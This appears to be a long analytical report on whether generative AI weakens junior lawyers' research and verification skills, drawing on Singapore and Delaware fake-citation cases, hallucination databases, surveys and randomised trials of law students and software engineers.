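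The comparisons rule out some other explanations. If a whole occupation were in trouble, older workers should have suffered too, and if employers had simply become less willing to hire young people, the gap should have appeared in every occupation. But the researchers couldn't assign AI to some employers and not others, so something else might have hurt beginners in exposed occupations over the same years, such as technology companies cutting recruitment after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

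Americans normally study law for three years after a four-year first degree, so few practise before they turn 25, and the study's 22-to-25 age group contains hardly any American lawyers. The study is good evidence that AI may be reducing entry-level work in exposed occupations generally, but it can't show whether law firms are hiring fewer juniors.

Recruitment figures from Britain are more direct, and they don't show a collapse. Graduates there have usually qualified as solicitors through a training contract, a period of paid work at a firm. Legal Cheek, a news site for law students and junior lawyers, reports that the number of these contracts has dipped recently. But firms have also been taking on more solicitor apprentices, who train on the job. With their places included, entry-level jobs in corporate law are around a record high. Some American firms have also expanded in London. Between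 the site's 2019 and 2026 lists, Sullivan & Cromwell went from six training contracts to 12, and Ropes & Gray from seven to 15. Firms in Britain evidently still want beginners, though these figures don't show what work trainees do.

Predictions about AI's effect on junior legal work in Singapore go beyond what the data show. *AI's disruption of law firms could hold lessons*, an article on Singapore Law Watch that appears to be a version of Yuen Thio's, estimates that firms using AI will need 20% to 30% fewer fresh graduates "for the same amount of product". A firm that used AI to win more business might still need just as many. Tong put the number of Singapore lawyers in practice at 6,400 in March 2026, 26% more than ten years earlier, but that total changes slowly and could hide a recent fall in hiring.

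The Ministry of Education's annual graduate employment survey would normally show such a fall, but its 2025 results for the National University of Singapore (*NUS*) and Singapore Management University (*SMU*) include no figures for law graduates. The ministry used to survey them a year after graduation. Now that practice training lasts a year instead of six months, it waits two years, so the class of 2024 will be in the 2026 survey. *As AI takes on legal work, what happens to the prestige*, an opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch, says that recent surveys still show strong employment for law graduates, but those surveys can only cover people who graduated in 2023 or earlier.

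If law graduates in the class of 2024 turn out to have done a little worse than earlier classes, AI will be only one possible reason, because the job market has weakened for graduates generally. Across Singapore's universities, 88.9% of graduates in the labour force had found work within six months of their final exams in 2025, down from 91.2% the year before, according to SUSS's *More Support for Graduates in Seeking Employment as Employment Outcomes Dip* (2026).

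## Do lawyers catch AI's errors, and will they still need to?

Singapore lawyers must verify whatever AI contributes to a court document, and they can have to pay out of their own pockets if they don't. Some have failed to do even the easiest check, looking up whether a case exists. We know less about how well lawyers do the difficult checks, because nobody keeps a public record of the exceptions and arguments they overlook.

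### What a lawyer has to check

Singapore's courts issued a guide on generative AI in September 2024 for everyone who files court documents. Assistant Registrar Tan Yu Qing (2025) quoted its main provisions in *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen*. Lawyers may use generative AI and need not declare it unless the court asks. They must check in a reliable source that every case, statute or article the AI mentions exists and supports the point it is cited for, and that any quotation is accurate. They may not rely on one generative AI tool to confirm another's output.

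In the oven example, these checks would have caught the invented case and the misread one, but not necessarily the missing exception.

The Ministry of Law's *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026), published on 6 March, comes closer to dealing with omissions. It is not binding, but it covers contracts and advice as well as court work. The ministry advises lawyers to check that an AI analysis is complete, including any requirements specific to the jurisdiction, and that the cases it cites are still good law. It also advises them to personally review anything with serious legal consequences before using it. Supervisors may check a sample of lower-risk work that is easy to correct.

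The ministry also wants lawyers to check AI's output more carefully when working outside their expertise. Nearly everything is outside a new lawyer's expertise, so juniors should check most carefully, although they are the least equipped to do so. The ministry seems aware of this difficulty, since it says that people with the necessary expertise should do the verification and that firms should use AI in ways that help junior lawyers become competent.

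Lawyers remain responsible for mistakes, whatever tool was used and whoever typed the question. They must also supervise their staff. Some Singapore firms now treat a breach of their AI rules as possible grounds for dismissal, as Oh (2025) reported in *Breaches of AI policy could be a sackable offence*.

### Who drafted, who signed and who noticed

*Tajudin* was the first reported Singapore case in which a lawyer cited a fictitious authority. The claimants had won a default judgment, and the defendant wanted the court to set it aside. In June 2025 the claimants' lawyer filed submissions arguing that occasional loans between acquaintances don't count as moneylending, and cited a case for this. The case name was made up, and the case number belonged to an unrelated matter.

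The opposing lawyer couldn't find the case and said so in an email on 18 July. Three days later the claimants' lawyer filed new submissions with a real case in its place, and told the court he was correcting typographical errors. He didn't admit that the first case was fictitious until Tan questioned him at the hearing. Nine days after the hearing, he said that a junior who had just joined the Bar "would have run this through an AI app".

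Tan gave this explanation no weight because the lawyer had offered no evidence for it and, as the senior on the file, he had to supervise the junior and read the cases himself. She ordered him to pay the defendant S$800 personally, and told both lawyers to give their clients a copy of her directions. The invented case had supported a well-established point and did not affect the result, so the claimants kept their judgment.

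The second case, *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another* (Mohan, 2026), involved more people and higher stakes. It dealt with three lawsuits over S$900,000 in loans. Goh Peck San, the borrowers' lawyer, had engaged another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, to help with research and with drafting the closing submissions. According to Sidhu, a paralegal did the research and wrote the first draft. Sidhu read it about twice, corrected minor grammar and typing errors, and sent it to Goh, who signed and filed it.

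The submissions cited two cases that did not exist. One combined the name of a real case with the number of another. The second was entirely invented. The lenders' lawyers discovered this and told the court in August 2025.

Goh and Sidhu had several chances to notice. Lawyers have to give the court a bundle of every authority they cite, and neither case was in it. They had also messaged each other about cited cases that neither could find. Goh explained that he was short of time and had not known that ChatGPT was a tool one could use. Sidhu said he had told his staff not to use AI. The paralegal had left the firm and did not answer his messages, so the court never confirmed that AI was involved, though Mohan thought it most likely.

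The lawyers offered to pay S$1,500 between them and asked to settle the matter privately. Mohan refused and ordered each to pay S$5,000. The fake cases concerned a central issue, which was which side had to prove whether the lender was exempt from the moneylending law. They could have affected the outcome. Mohan also rejected Sidhu's offer to pay Goh's share, because the lawyer who signs the submissions can't pass on the duty to verify them. He warned that future offenders might face disciplinary action.

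In the third case, from Delaware, the cited decisions were real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and propositions of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used generative AI to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

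According to Brinsa, this lawyer headed the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules for using the technology and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court did not penalise the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

In all three cases, opponents found errors that the lawyers responsible had not checked for. Opponents are good at finding such errors because they want the citations to be wrong. When a client receives a flawed memo, no opponent reads it, and the client will usually take the advice.

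### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. He had identified 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which he says reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

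New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts, and has concluded that they are not a major one.

The fall is encouraging, but a decision can come months after the filing. The invented authorities in the Goh and Sidhu case were added to the submissions in July 2025, and Mohan ruled on the costs the following March. Charlotin may also add more decisions from recent quarters. The decline across all litigants may not hold for lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted the American entries involving a lawyer. There were 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026, with more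 than two months of the year left.

None of these figures gives a failure rate. That would require the number of AI-assisted filings that contained an error the lawyer missed, divided by the number of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin has only part of the first number, because his list leaves out:

- errors that nobody noticed
- errors that the other side noticed but the court never discussed
- errors in advice, contracts and other documents that no judge reads

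Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI in court filings, since most courts don't require them to declare it. If the number of recorded hallucination cases doubles, lawyers may have become twice as careless, twice as many may be using AI, or judges may have become quicker to suspect it. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

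Scientific papers are easier to audit because they are public and their references follow a standard form. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Someone could attempt the same check on American court filings. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, already has software that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. Such a check would measure how often filings cite invented cases, but it would not detect real cases that a lawyer had misdescribed.

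### Missing skill or skipped checking?

The Singapore cases are evidence that lawyers skipped checks. Tan pointed out that a simple search on LawNet, the profession's research database, would have exposed the invented case in *Tajudin*, and Mohan said that checking whether the two authorities existed was "not an onerous task". A law student could have done it. Sidhu even had enough legal skill to realise that two cases he had sent to Goh did not support the argument, but he forgot to tell him.

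The Delaware lawyer's correction is more ambiguous. To correct a misdescribed case, a lawyer has to read it and work out what the judge decided. He may have been unable to do that, but he was much more likely in a hurry.

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, fits the case of the Delaware lawyer, who knew he was using AI, better than it fits Goh's. Goh said it had not occurred to him that Sidhu might have used anything but traditional research tools, so he was trusting a colleague's draft. Once a draft has passed through two or three people, the person who signs it may not know that AI was used to write any of it, and each reviewer can assume that someone else has looked up the cases.

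Senior lawyers make these mistakes too. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and that the reference was understood to have come from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. The claimants' lawyer in *Tajudin* was the senior lawyer on his file. A Colorado lawyer discovered fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. Vaquill reports that he was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of it.

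Lawyers who were already senior in 2025 must have learned research without generative AI. Those who submitted false citations had the skill to check them but didn't, so their mistakes are a reason not to use the false-citation cases as evidence for Menon's warning. A junior with weak research skills who looked up every case would have done better.

But the database is a poor place to look for missing skill. Hicks divides AI's legal mistakes into four kinds according to what catches them. A lookup tool catches a fake case, a careful reading catches a real case that doesn't support the point, and a citator, which tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, catches bad law. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can catch the fourth kind, a weak argument, such as one that concedes a point the client could have contested.

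Judges mostly find out about the first two kinds, because opponents complain about them. An opponent who notices that the other side has forgotten its best argument will keep quiet. If young lawyers were getting worse at analysis, their clients would lose more often or settle for less, but those outcomes would not appear on Charlotin's list.

### What the surveys measured

Lawyers and other workers have answered many questions about checking AI's work, usually in surveys run or funded by companies with something to sell. Menon relies most on the following two surveys.

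The finding that 46% of workers evaluated AI's output only "rarely or sometimes" comes from a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, according to a footnote to Menon's April speech. The respondents worked in all sorts of jobs. Many were presumably using AI for things that hardly need checking, such as rewording an email, and few had a professional duty to verify anything. They were also reporting their own habits, which people tend to describe generously. The survey makes it plausible that many lawyers check too little, but it doesn't show how many.

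The other figure comes from a LexisNexis survey, in which 69% of UK legal professionals worried about how new lawyers check sources. LexisNexis sells AI tools and the databases lawyers use to check sources. Menon explained that the worry arises because many new lawyers have used AI for research since university. But some respondents may have been reacting to news about the fake cases, most of which were not the work of new lawyers.

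Other surveys had similar results. In a 2026 LexisNexis survey in Australia, 39.3% of legal professionals named relying on inaccurate or fabricated information as a concern about AI, the most common answer, and 35.7% named over-reliance on AI. In a 2025 survey by its competitor Thomson Reuters, the largest concern was the erosion of professional skills development. Lawyers in Western Australia told their Law Society that their most common safeguard was having a lawyer verify the output, as the Federal Court of Australia noted in a passage that Mohan quoted.

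In these surveys, lawyers say they check AI's work but worry that others don't or can't. That worry is a good reason to test whether juniors can find the errors in flawed memos, but none of the surveys did so.

### What if AI makes fewer mistakes?

Menon's warning matters less if AI becomes so reliable that people's checking hardly makes a difference. This is the best argument against him, and AI's recent progress has made it stronger. The risk to clients depends on two things:

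errors missed = AI error rate × (1 − share caught)

The "share caught" is the proportion of AI's errors that the lawyer finds. Suppose that a firm produces 100 memos with AI and that no memo contains more than one error. These numbers are invented:

| Errors in 100 AI memos | Share the lawyers catch | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | none | 2 |

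The first two rows show Menon's worry. When lawyers who used to catch 90% of errors catch only half, clients receive five flawed memos instead of one. In the third row, AI has improved enough to offset the whole decline in skill. In the last row, lawyers have stopped checking altogether, yet clients are better off than in the second row, where lawyers checked a worse AI's work.

More generally, if lawyers miss a larger share of AI's errors, AI has to make proportionally fewer errors to keep the number of uncaught ones the same. If lawyers go from catching 90% of errors to catching 50%, the share they miss rises fivefold, so AI must make a fifth as many. That is a big improvement, but a plausible one given how far AI has come since Vals AI's 2025 tests.

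Software can also take over some of the checking. Free Law Project's lookup tool takes a user to a cited case, and people can connect the organisation's database to their AI assistants so that the assistants can search real decisions while writing. It is also building a free citator. Commercial citators have existed for decades, but they require paid subscriptions. A firm that ran every brief through tools like these would have caught the fake cases in both Singapore disputes before filing, even if none of its lawyers were competent.

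### Rarer errors may be harder ones

The formula treats all errors alike, so it doesn't show an important way in which better AI could disappoint. Suppose 8 of the 10 errors in the first row are invented cases and the other 2 are missing exceptions, like the one in the oven memo. The lawyers catch all 8 invented cases and 1 of the 2 omissions, or 90% of the errors. Then the firm buys a better tool that never invents a case but still leaves out the 2 exceptions. The lawyers are as skilled as before, but they now catch only 1 of 2 errors, or 50%.

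The client gains nothing from this improvement, because one error still reaches them. If the firm's next lawyers are worse at research and miss both omissions, two would reach the client, doubling the number of flawed memos even though AI had become five times as accurate.

Something like this may already be happening. Harvey, which sells legal AI, tested AI-written briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases were real, and the mistakes could pass for ordinary legal writing. A citator would catch only the reliance on decisions that had been set aside.

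Rarer errors may also make people less attentive. At 2 errors in 100 memos, a junior will on average read 49 good memos for every bad one, and few people can read the fiftieth as sceptically as the first. The firm will also notice that its lawyers now find a fifth as many errors per hour of checking as they used to, and may reasonably cut the hours. The junior then loses much of the practice of checking memos as well as the practice of writing them.

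These points don't support the warning if AI also gets better at the hard parts of legal work, and there is no obvious reason why its progress should stop at inventing fewer cases. An AI that can apply the limitation statute thoroughly is less likely than a tired junior to overlook part payment, but it can't take account of the instalment the restaurant paid three years ago unless someone tells it. Checking AI's answers against facts outside the file will probably remain valuable longest, and to do that a lawyer has to know which facts matter. Someone who learned the law mainly by reading AI's answers may also overlook the same things the AI does, and so be poor at catching its errors.

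### Responsibility and unsettled questions

Courts will keep holding lawyers responsible for what they sign, however good AI becomes. This gives lawyers a reason to keep their skills, but it doesn't show whether human checking works. Goh accepted that he had a duty to verify the submissions, yet he filed them unchecked. A court can also hold a lawyer responsible for an error that the lawyer could not have found.

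The ban on confirming one AI tool's output with another also dates from September 2024, when the tools were much weaker. It made sense then, because a chatbot might well confirm that a case it had invented was real. The ban looks more doubtful for a system that opens the judgment in an official database and displays the relevant paragraph. If AI checkers come to find more errors than lawyers do, the courts may have to reconsider. Until then, Singapore's lawyers must do the checking themselves, so they need the skill to do it even if a machine could do it better.

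Some legal questions have no settled answer to check against. Singapore law also restarts the six-year limit when a debtor acknowledges the debt in writing. Suppose the restaurant never paid an instalment, but its manager sent an email two years ago saying "we really must sort out the oven account". One judge might read this as an acknowledgement and another as a polite remark that admits nothing. A lookup tool or a citator couldn't find an error in a memo that confidently picks either answer, and the memo's choice wouldn't count as an error in the formula.

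Better AI can still help by finding similar emails in earlier cases and setting out the arguments on both sides. But someone has to advise the company whether the claim is worth the cost of suing, and notice if the AI has made a doubtful claim sound safe. To do either, a lawyer needs a sense of how strong the arguments are, the kind of judgment Menon thinks juniors used to develop by working through research problems on their own.

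## What happened when law students used AI and then had to work without it?

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, some law students used AI to work out an unfamiliar area of law. When all the students then had to apply that law without AI, those who had used it earlier did better than their classmates. The four professors who ran the trial had predicted the opposite. The result is good evidence against the idea that lawyers who use AI to help with the reading won't be able to manage without it. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of working this way for years, which is Menon's main concern.

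### Four tasks in three hours

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published the trial in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Schwarcz had already helped run trials of how well students work with AI. He said on the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he considered damage to lawyers' judgment and development AI's most important risk, but knew of hardly any evidence about it. The paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), describes the trial as the first empirical test of that concern.

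About 100 second- and third-year students took part in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to start with or without AI. If students had chosen, the AI users might have been keener on technology or further behind with their studies, and either could have affected their results. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so a large gap between the two groups is probably due to the AI.

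Each student played a junior at a law firm who receives emails from a partner. The subject was servitudes on personal property, which are conditions on a movable thing that bind later owners. (A piano maker might sell a piano on condition that nobody who buys it later may move it out of the concert hall.) Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | AI group | Comparison group |
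|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the rule and its exceptions, using five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The AI group used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the leading models. The researchers told these students to upload the sources and ask the AI to synthesize the rule. The students then had to read the sources themselves, check the AI's answer against them, and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear or lacking detail. Schwarcz wanted this to resemble how a careful junior lawyer would use a legal research tool.

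The researchers also preregistered their main prediction, meaning they recorded it before they had any results. They expected the AI group to write better first memos and then do worse at applying the law, because research outside law had found that people engage less with material when AI helps them. Preregistration prevents researchers from presenting whatever they found as what they had expected. Here it also makes the good news about AI more believable, since the researchers had designed the trial to detect harm.

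### Better memos and equal recall

The AI group's first memos scored 60% higher than the comparison group's, according to *The research synthesis* (2026), a review of work on AI and education. The gap of 1.20 standard deviations is very large for this kind of experiment. The Indian law firm AMS Shardul reports that the average student without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality, and the average student with it at the 71st. In the first such trial, GPT-4 barely improved the quality of students' analysis.

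Both groups then answered the multiple-choice questions from memory. One averaged 3.86 correct answers out of six and the other 3.88. The trial found no sign that AI had harmed recall, but with only six questions and about 50 students in each group, it could have missed a real gap of up to about half a question in either direction.

The researchers had predicted that using AI earlier would hurt students' performance on the third task. The partner sent a new set of facts and asked for the strengths and weaknesses of the client's position, the arguments the client should make, and replies to the other side's arguments. Students who had used AI for the first memo scored 24% higher on this task, which they did without AI. Schwarcz called the result "the exact opposite of what we hypothesized".

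### Did they understand the law better, or have better notes?

Schwarcz's explanation is that AI helped the students understand the rule, and that they carried this understanding into the next task. He bases this on a further analysis, in which the AI group's advantage on the second memo disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first. Roughly speaking, among students whose first memos were equally good, those who had used AI did no better on the second than those who hadn't.

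The analysis fits his explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned AI, not the quality of the first memo. A student who writes a good memo alone is probably more able than one who needs AI to write an equally good one, so this comparison is between different kinds of student.

Another, simpler explanation is that the AI group had better notes, since they could consult their first memo, which AI had helped them write, while writing the second. *The research synthesis* favours this explanation. The multiple-choice results also support it, because the AI group had no advantage when students had to rely on memory and gained one only when they could consult their memos. But six questions are a crude measure of understanding, and someone can grasp how a rule fits together without remembering more of its details.

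The difference matters when juniors have to work away from their desks. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that AI could make them better at oral argument, client meetings and discussions with partners. He told the legal news service Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer" (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). If the benefit was mostly in the notes, it will help a junior write the next memo but do less for one who has to answer a judge's question on the spot. The researchers could have tested the two explanations by taking the first memo away from half the students before the third task.

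### The time they spent

Commenters on the Leiter Reports blog post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) discussed whether the comparison was fair. One reader objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo. In this reader's view, the students without AI had time only for a cursory reading, and AI looked good because it was compared with rushed work.

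Schwarcz replied that the sources totaled 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, and that the memo only had to be around 750 words. The researchers had tested the time limit beforehand and paid students more for doing well. The comparison group took 69.46 minutes on average, which he saw as a sign that the 75-minute limit was long enough. But an average so close to the limit could also mean that many students were writing until the last minute. He accepted that some students would have done better with more time, but added that lawyers often work to tight deadlines.

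The critic put the AI group's average at 61 minutes, a figure Schwarcz didn't dispute. So AI saved these students about eight minutes, or 12%. They evidently spent most of the hour reading, checking and writing, much as their classmates did.

This makes the result less reassuring for law firms than it first appears. The students still did most of the work, with help from AI, so the result may not hold at a firm that buys AI to cut a 70-minute task to 15 minutes. Schwarcz suspects that many firms "don't care about the long-term development of their lawyers", though he admitted this was a little cynical.

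### When everyone revised with AI

For the last task, both groups had 20 minutes to improve their second memo with Gemini. The researchers expected all the memos to improve, and the weakest to improve most. The weaker memos improved, but the stronger ones often got worse. According to AMS Shardul, the lowest scorers gained nearly two points and the best memos lost as many as eight.

Schwarcz thinks the strong students deferred too much to the AI because they were tired and short of time after nearly three hours of work. He has noticed in his own writing that AI can change a few words and make a precise sentence ambiguous, and an author who knows the intended meaning may easily miss the change. But he made clear that this explanation is speculation, and the trial cannot test it because no student revised a memo while rested or with plenty of time.

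Nobody revised without AI, so we can't tell how much of the change AI caused. Some of it would probably have happened anyway. In any batch, some of the highest-scoring memos were graded a little generously and will tend to score lower if graded again, while unlucky memos at the bottom will tend to rise. This effect, called regression to the mean, produces the same pattern of falling highs and rising lows. It may not account for losses as large as eight points, but the revision result is much less certain than the result for the third task.

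Earlier research on whether AI holds back strong students is mixed. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4 and found that it helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Duncan, in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, reported that scores rose by 45% among the weaker of the 48 students and fell by 20% among those at the top of the class. But strong students also benefited in the later trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview, so the problem may depend on the model or the task. Using AI to revise a finished argument gives it more chances to make good work worse than using it to start from scratch.

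If AI did spoil the best memos, the students who accepted its changes were among those best equipped to notice, because they had just written a strong analysis of the same problem. That would complicate Menon's argument by suggesting that legal skill isn't enough to catch AI's mistakes when people are tired or in a hurry. Users are also poor judges of how much AI has helped them, which may make the problem worse. *The research synthesis* reports that participants in the Vincent AI trial rated the tools about equally helpful on all six tasks, even though the measured benefit on one of them, drafting a confidentiality agreement, was zero.

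### Learning one rule and learning how to research

The trial tested whether students had learned the legal rule on servitudes. Menon's broader worry is whether lawyers learn to work out a rule for themselves from unfamiliar cases. A student could learn the rule on servitudes very well without getting any better at researching the next topic.

Schwarcz makes the same distinction about his own teaching. He said students will forget most of the tort and contract law he teaches, and that his main aim is to give them the skills to learn law. He told the podcast's hosts that there was no data yet on how AI affects those skills in the long run, and that he still considered it a big risk. The paper warns that new lawyers need to learn "to sit with a hard question, to trace an argument through its premises", as quoted by Midwest Frontier AI.

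To test the general skill, the researchers could have given both groups a second set of sources on another unfamiliar subject and asked everyone to write the synthesis without AI. Even then, a difference would have been surprising, because the comparison group had practised synthesis for only 70 minutes, and nobody becomes noticeably better at legal research in that time. Any effect of losing the practice would have to build up over hundreds of memos, so the trial couldn't have detected the harm Menon predicts, even if he is right.

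The students had also completed at least a year of law school. They already knew how to read a judgment and tell a rule from an exception, so they could check the AI's answer. A beginner who has always relied on AI might get less from the same instructions. Schwarcz is cautious about this and doesn't let his first-year students use AI.

The trial also didn't measure whether the students could find AI's mistakes. AMS Shardul notes that the AI group's memos contained no more hallucinations than the others, and concludes that verification works when someone does it. That may be true, but the students may have had few mistakes to catch. Gemini was working from 12 pages that contained all the law it needed, which leaves far less room for error than an open search. To measure how well the students checked, the trial would have had to plant errors in the AI's synthesis.

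AI can do much worse when it isn't given the right sources. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer AI systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law early that year. Ten of these concerned court orders to carry out a contract, an area of law that India's parliament changed in 2018. ChatGPT got 70% of those ten right, the search engine Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. All three sometimes rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 when their answer was wrong. Newer models would probably score higher, but a junior who trusted such a wrong answer would start from the wrong rule, and remembering it well would not help.

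John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Students who had come across several invented cases averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they checked AI's citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But careful students may find more fakes, so the survey can't show that a bad experience makes people careful. Of the students surveyed, 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Without instruction, many students probably don't follow the routine that the Minnesota group was given.

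The assignment was also more structured than most legal work. The partner supplied the sources and split the job into stages, which a real partner rarely does. Another reader at Leiter Reports pointed out that both memos gave students a framework to fill in, whereas a lawyer advising a client in an emotionally or strategically difficult matter has to work out the framework. The authors say that the artificial structure may be one reason the AI helped. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026) quotes their resulting advice that lawyers should use AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a project, and mainly where they can assess the output themselves.

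A supervisor could therefore reasonably conclude that an upper-year student or new lawyer who uses AI to start learning a subject, and then reads the sources, is unlikely to understand the subject any less well. This bears on the fourth of the six steps in Menon's argument, that skills weaken or never form. It rules out one quick way that could happen, but skills could still suffer slowly through years of missed practice.

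### Other tests of legal learning

Researchers have mostly measured how well people do legal work while they have AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) lists several such experiments, none of which tested what people had learned once the AI was taken away. In one, by Nielsen and colleagues, 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

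AI can explain law well. Stanford University (2026) reported on a study in which law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after a contracts class. The professors and AI systems answered them, and the professors then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor, but the study did not test whether students learned from the answers.

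A trial from Tsinghua University in Beijing measured learning and followed some of the students for a month. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system in which a student works through a legal problem in conversation with several AI characters, such as an explainer and a mentor. The team that built it randomly assigned 131 students to prepare for bar exam questions with this system, with an ordinary chatbot, or with the same chatbot told to act as an expert tutor. All three tools used the same underlying model. The team excluded 20 students who had barely engaged, leaving 37 in each group.

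Everyone took a test of civil and criminal law before studying and a new one of similar difficulty afterwards. On a 100-point scale, scores rose by an average of 15.7 points with the chatbot, 18.5 with the tutor and 22.8 with AI Cosmos. The gap between AI Cosmos and the plain chatbot is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between AI Cosmos and the tutor could easily be. The AI Cosmos students typed about as much as the others but spread it over 51 turns instead of 29, so they were probably doing more of the reasoning in small steps.

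About four weeks later, 18 students from each group took another test. Those who had used the plain chatbot still scored 14.7 points above their starting scores, and those who had used AI Cosmos scored 18.9 points above theirs. With so few students, the difference between the groups may be due to chance. But both groups clearly learned some law with AI and still knew it a month later. Every group had AI, so these results don't show whether the students would have learned more from a textbook or a human teacher.

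The gains also varied by type of question. Scores rose by 18 to 27 points, depending on the group, when students had to choose the right answer for a set of facts, but by only 6 to 8 points when they had to write out an argument. On the written questions, the system they had used made no detectable difference. Written argument is much closer to the drafting and reasoning that Menon wants juniors to practise.

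## What do experiments outside law show about AI and skill?

In experiments in other fields, some people who learned with AI did worse than others once they had to work without it, and some did better. Those who let the AI supply the answers usually did worst. Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, so they are better evidence of how AI can interfere with learning than of the effects of using it for years.

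### Better practice, worse exams

In a much-cited trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey into three groups. One practised maths with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, one with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and one without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI. According to Fan's (2026) evidence review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI but 17% lower in the exam, so the practice scores alone would have misled a teacher about whether the chatbot was working.

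The hints largely prevented the harm. Students who got them scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students without AI. Still, they don't seem to have learned anything extra, despite their higher practice scores.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested professional software engineers, who are closer to Menon's young lawyers. The engineers had to learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code), and some were allowed to use AI. Fan reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the task significantly faster. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) says the weaker skills included reading code and debugging. Debugging means working out why code goes wrong, so this is one of the few results that bear on the ability to check.

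### How big is a 17% drop?

Both trials found a drop of 17%, but the engineers' drop was much larger relative to how widely scores varied, which percentages don't show. If nearly everyone scores between 70 and 80, losing ten points takes an average person to the bottom of the group. The same loss would change their standing far less if scores ran from 20 to 100.

Researchers therefore divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The result is a standardised effect size, often called Cohen's *d*:

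*d* = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

In the first trial in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people who had practised with AI later solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for people who had practised alone. The standard deviation was about 38 points, so the AI group scored about 0.45 standard deviations lower (*d* ≈ −0.45). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person from the AI group would have ranked at about the 33rd percentile of the other group.

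The gap for the engineers was 0.74 standard deviations. In Turkey, students who used the ordinary chatbot finished only 0.18 standard deviations behind those who got hints, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

### Fifteen minutes of fractions

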